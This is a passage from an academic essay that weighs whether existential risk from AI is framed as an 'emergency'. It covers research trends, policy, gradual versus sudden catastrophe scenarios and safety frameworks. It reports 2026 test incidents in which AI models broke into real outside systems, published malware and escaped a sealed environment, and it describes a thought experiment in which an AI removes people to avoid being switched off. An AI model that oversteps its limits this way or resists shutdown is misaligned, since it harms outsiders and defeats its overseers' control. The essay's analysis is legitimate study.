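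The experiments also do not test Calhoun's idea directly. Hoes and Gilardi compared headlines about different dangers, but a test of the emergency imaginary would need to compare a sudden catastrophe with an equally terrible one that unfolds over decades. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats their result as evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim about individuals, and leaves funding, expertise and the agendas of institutions as open questions.

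### Research, money and law

Calhoun's own claim was about budgets and institutions. He thought that emergencies drew money away from long-term development. There is little direct evidence of a similar shift in AI. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Jecker and colleagues report that the philosopher William MacAskill, one of its leading advocates, concedes that it favours moving resources from present concerns, such as global poverty, to preventing existential risk. But moving money away from global poverty would not reduce funding for work on biased algorithms.

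Conference papers are a rough measure of research effort. Silva used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Papers on AI safety rose from 34 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 (6.4 per cent). Papers on AI ethics stayed at roughly 5 to 7 per cent of the total, while their number nearly quadrupled, from 318 to 1,213. That is not what one would expect if safety research had simply displaced ethics research. However, critics can point to the general machine-learning and language conferences, where the share of ethics papers fell to 4.2 per cent. Nobody knows how fast ethics research would have grown if safety research had not.

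Few of the safety papers mention social harms or focus on catastrophe, so they fit neither side's expectations very well. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mention race and none names Black communities. Only 11 per cent mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3 per cent, deal mainly with deception by AI systems, tests for dangerous abilities, biological risks or methods for controlling an AI that may not be trustworthy. Most of the rest are about how models work inside, how to attack them and how to train them to behave.

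Silva concludes that harms are classed as "catastrophe" or "bias" according to who is harmed rather than how severely. The low figure for catastrophe suggests another explanation, that technical researchers may prefer problems they can measure on a model. About 94 per cent of the safety papers rely on automated measurements, and about 1 per cent study people. If so, these researchers would have neglected present harms even if nobody had warned of extinction.

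Both results depend on how Silva sorted the papers. The instructions sent most work on social bias in language models to the ethics category, so the absence of race from the safety category is partly a result of those instructions, as Silva acknowledges. A separate check that did not rely on the categories found that only 3 of 254 papers focused on race described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. Some of those 254 papers report that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harm speakers of African American English. The count of 28 probably understates interest in catastrophe, because each paper received only one main topic, and a researcher may study the inner workings of models in order to prevent a disaster.

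Company policy gives the critics a stronger case. The leading AI developers publish frameworks that specify which dangers require them to act, mainly weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most have no threshold for discrimination, although Silva names Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. Under most of these frameworks, a model could put Black users at a disadvantage in housing or employment without triggering any safeguard. It is unclear whether the companies would have written rules on discrimination if they had worried less about catastrophe.

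Bareis and colleagues point to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made large technology companies legally liable. Critics thought such bills steered American debate towards speculative threats, but the governor vetoed this one in 2024, so it can hardly have taken the place of other laws. Bareis and colleagues also believe that ties between the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance helped make existential risk central to American policy. This is hard to reconcile with Andreessen's own manifesto, in which he treats caution about AI as an obstacle to progress. Oldenburg and Papyshev instead see American policy moving towards faster development, and cite President Trump's 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.

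They describe the European Union's AI Act as focusing on present harms, and note that Britain's AI Security Institute works on bias as well as loss of control. They admit that it is unclear how ideas about AI risk reach policymakers, and suggest that researchers interview the people involved. Nobody has yet identified a law on present harms that failed because legislators were preoccupied with extinction. In the United States, people who worry about bias and people who worry about extinction may both be losing influence to those who want to build AI faster.

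## Whether existential risk from AI has the features of an emergency

The argument against treating AI risk as an emergency starts from the premise that people who warn of extinction present it as sudden and exceptional. In Calhoun's account, people picture an emergency as sudden, unpredictable, abnormal and brief, and they usually watch it from somewhere safe. Extinction from AI, as the warnings describe it, has only some of these features.

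### Sudden but not brief

Of the features of an emergency, suddenness fits existential risk from AI best, at least where the fear is that AI systems will seize control. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, understands a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" rather than many bad events that add up. Kasirzadeh considers this the predominant view of AI risk. But Ord thinks threats to humanity can also be gradual, and he describes climate change as a gradual process with a delayed onset.

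Existential risk from AI does not fit well with the brevity of Calhoun's emergencies, which are supposed to be short because normal life resumes afterwards. A takeover might last only days, but the people who fear one cannot expect order to return after extinction. At most, the period of danger beforehand might be short. Anna Salamon (2022), in *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?*, describes a "highest risk period" that could come within a couple of years or after more than thirty.

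### Forecasts, competition and the people at risk

Salamon's range of dates is wide, but a danger can be predictable in Calhoun's sense even if its date is uncertain. He thought people could foresee the kinds of trouble ahead and who was exposed to them. Those who warn about AI claim to foresee both, and Bareis and colleagues found forecasts very common in the scholarly literature. Forecasting is also part of regulation. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to estimate when they might build models more dangerous than any they have now, according to Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

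Many of those who warn of existential risk from AI also trace the danger to ordinary business. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls for coordination across the industry to prevent "race-to-the-bottom dynamics". Zhang and colleagues report that in February 2026 Anthropic had dropped a commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. A company that pauses alone may fall behind. This explanation is structural, much like Calhoun's when he traces a war to debt and coffee prices. Such explanations are less common in the academic papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed.

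Calhoun's distant observer, who watches other people's suffering on television, is also a poor match for people who expect to be among the victims of AI. Rob Bensinger, in a reply to Salamon, writes of the high probability he places on AI "killing me and my loved ones", and says that the idea of dying this way feels vividly real to him. People with this expectation can still mistake a local point of view for a universal one, as Jecker and colleagues complain, because people who face the same danger can have different priorities.

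### Would "crisis" be a better word?

Calhoun associates the word "crisis" with a turning point, which is close to what Ord means when he calls an existential catastrophe "the decisive moment of human history". The word also doesn't imply that things will go back to normal. The first premise would therefore be more accurate as the charge that people present AI as a crisis.

If the critic called existential risk from AI a "crisis" instead of an "emergency", Calhoun's charge that emergencies reassure people about the existing order would no longer apply, since a crisis may end that order. The critic could still charge that people look at one moment and ignore what led up to it. But the word "crisis" fits only if there is a turning point, and some accounts of existential risk from AI do not have one.

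### Catastrophe all at once or bit by bit

Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture of existential risk from AI the *decisive* hypothesis. It concerns abrupt, large-scale events that wipe out humanity or leave it unable to recover. Her main example is Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI acquires computing power to pursue this goal, which makes it better able to acquire more, along with factories and energy. People might switch it off, so it has a reason to get rid of them. Its control spreads quickly because finance, industry and communications are closely connected. Nothing limits its growth in the way that running short of prey limits a population of predators.

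In the *accumulative* hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society over time, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an imaginary 2040 in which no single problem threatens human survival. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and companies have resisted the taxes needed for an adequate basic income. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have left people unsure whether to trust the news or even messages from friends. Governments use AI to watch their citizens, who have learned to keep quiet. Hackers control networks of household devices.

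Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Financial markets, already unstable, collapse. People riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Small faults in AI systems worsen and spread to hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own troubles to help one another, regional conflicts become larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

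One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Her reply explains why a collapse might be worldwide but not why it would be permanent, and the world's economies recovered from the pandemic. She presents her 2040 scenario as a thought experiment and calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis.

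Even this slow catastrophe ends suddenly. Someone who started paying attention on the night of the blackout would see an emergency and miss the events of the preceding years that made the blackout so destructive. Calhoun thought people made the same mistake about the Ethiopian famine of 1984–85.

In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He begins by assuming that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that nobody builds anything like the paperclip maker. He then argues that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make one another worse, and that together they could amount to an existential catastrophe.

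Most of the argument rests on how the harms interact. Bales thinks some of them reduce a society's ability to deal with the rest. As inequality grows, people who cannot get into the elite may try to overthrow it. Frequent cyberattacks use up money and staff, much as COVID-19 used up the spare capacity of British hospitals, and the public may succumb to "disaster fatigue", which is similar to the fatigue that Calhoun's aid agencies complained about. Rich people can pay for private hospitals and gated communities, so they notice less of the damage and have less reason to act. Their position is something like that of Calhoun's distant observer, except that they live in the same country as the people who are harmed.

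Two of the outcomes Bales describes could happen without a final shock. A small group might use AI to gain power and then keep it. Or people might gradually hand power to AI, because companies and governments that let it make their decisions do better than those that don't. AI systems would then run most of society, and might pursue things that are easy to measure, such as economic output, at the expense of human well-being. Nobody could withdraw without losing out to competitors. Everyone might survive, but this could still be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense, because humanity would have permanently lost the chance of a much better future. Bales adds that AI systems could more easily take over such a society by force.

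He admits that this is speculative and deliberately leaves aside how AI might make society more resilient. He makes a good case that the danger deserves study but does not try to show that it is likely.

### When slow harm is existential

If Kasirzadeh and Bales are right, slow harm can be existential. The critic's second premise, that AI's main harms are gradual and come from ordinary business, could then be true even if humanity's future is at stake. Rules against mass surveillance or disinformation might reduce existential risk as well as present harm.

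This does not make every slow harm existential, as Kasirzadeh acknowledges. A health-care algorithm that refers too few Black patients is unjust even if it does not bring the collapse of civilisation any closer. Anyone who cared about it only as a step towards extinction would be neglecting those patients.

The critic's best answer is that these are the ideas of a few philosophers, whereas the public and lawmakers still picture an abrupt catastrophe. Kasirzadeh agrees that this picture has shaped what most people imagine. Some recent laws also support the point. Zhang and colleagues describe a California rule that gives AI developers 24 hours to report incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and a New York law, taking effect in 2027, that gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents. Such deadlines work for events that someone can date, so they would not make anyone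 report a gradual harm such as a country's loss of trust in its news.

The answer is less convincing for regulation as a whole. China's existing rules mainly concern online content and security, and one national standard covers 31 kinds of risk, including discrimination. The European code lists harmful manipulation of people among its four catastrophic risks, and manipulation could easily build up over years.

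### How people in AI safety use the word

Salamon has been trying to interest people in AI safety since about 2008. People kept telling her that they had put parts of their lives on hold because AI was an "emergency", which prompted her essay. She thinks a sensible response depends partly on how long the emergency will last and on whether people know what to do. Skipping sleep may make sense for someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but not for someone who has a year. Long hours at a mind-numbing job make sense if they will certainly save your home. If nobody knows what will help, people should be slower to give up the health, friendships and wide interests that make them capable in general.

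Salamon thinks that AI could well kill everyone, but that nobody has an accurate "map" of how to prevent it. She therefore wants people to build abilities that would help in many situations, such as honesty, scientific knowledge and experience of working in groups. Her argument applies to one person's life something close to Calhoun's complaint that relief takes money from long-term development. The difference is that Salamon accepts the danger and objects only to how people respond to it. Bensinger liked her essay but thought many people needed to hear nearly the opposite, that they could achieve more if they asked more of themselves.

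In a comment below the essay, Salamon suggests that false emergencies spread because a message to drop everything and warn others gets passed on, and people in a hurry are bad at checking it. She adds that this does not make any particular warning false. The same caution applies to Calhoun's account, which attributes the spread of emergencies to television and fundraising.

Governments use the category of emergency more formally. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese law divides emergency work into four phases: preventing and preparing for disasters, watching for early signs, responding, and rebuilding. In a revised version of *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Zhang and colleagues propose using *frontier safety policies* for the first two phases. Under such a policy, a developer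 decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. The developer tests for these abilities regularly and must add safeguards to, or withhold, any model that crosses the threshold.

They use "emergency" to mean a catastrophe of roughly this kind, or one in which an AI escapes human control. They compare their proposal to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, because they want to prevent the disaster and not just limit the damage. This emphasis is sensible because recovery, the fourth phase, would be useless after extinction.

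Such preparation answers part of Calhoun's complaint, because officials who plan years ahead are not treating the trouble as unforeseeable or brief. Calhoun wanted this kind of planning, and a building code, for example, changes how people build every day. But in 2010 he counted "preparedness" among the measures that leave the existing order in place, and a safety policy does leave the race between companies in place. Companies also write most of these policies themselves. Of the 20 that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one, eight had not done so.

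Concern about catastrophe from AI can include concern about gradual change. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, the policy director of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which danger rises gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

### The test incidents of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which testers asked a model to find information hidden on a practice target and told it that it had no internet access. Because of a configuration error, the model did have access, and it broke into real systems. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15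 outside systems installed it.

There is a good case for treating these incidents as exceptions, in which something broke in a system that normally works and engineers repaired it. Meta blamed an error by its testing partner, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Irregular, which ran Google's test, had since fixed every problem it knew of, and that Google's model stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, Anthropic judged the first three cases, which involved six of 141,006 test runs, to be closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. The company later found a fourth case, but a search of about 481 million records turned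 up nothing else as serious.

The other reading is based on how often such incidents happened. Meta's case was the third in recent weeks, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Irregular's faulty set-up explains several incidents but not all. OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. In another test, the UK AI Security Institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, and the model still took unauthorised actions.

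Besides, an open connection explains how the models reached real systems but not why they attacked them. By September Anthropic had revised its July explanation, admitting that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, giving it clearer signs that the internet was real, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. The company concluded that its models had explained away inconvenient evidence and pursued their task recklessly. It had seen milder forms of both problems in earlier models.

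Some of this can be traced to ordinary working practices. According to Anthropic's August post, by the spring of 2026 its staff were producing training tasks faster than they could check them, and during a freeze of about a month they flagged more than 10 per cent as faulty. Some of the faulty tasks rewarded cheating. Many training tasks are also simulations, which may make a model more likely to treat an unclear situation as a simulation. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises in respecting limits, but chose a version without them, partly because employees found it more usable. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. Hacking tests reward persistence, and developers run them thousands of times, so even a rare failure is likely to happen eventually, which is close to what Charles Perrow meant by a normal accident.

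The structural reading also has gaps. Anthropic found no single root cause, and the biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on. Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the test, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs and two later models did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The two readings are compatible, since the configuration error let the models out and their training affected what they did next. But someone who sees the pattern as well as the error will fix the connection and also ask whether companies are building models faster than they can check them.

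The incidents also refute the general charge that dangerous behaviour by AI is merely speculative, because models broke into the systems of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. The charge still has some force against warnings of extinction. Anthropic found no sign that its models had goals beyond the exercise, worked together or tried to hide what they did. It calls the incidents "warning shots" because more capable systems could do more harm, which is reasonable but still an inference. Most of the evidence comes from the companies, although Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR. Critics who want more attention paid to the harm AI already does have reason to care about the incidents too, since they harmed outsiders during ordinary product development.
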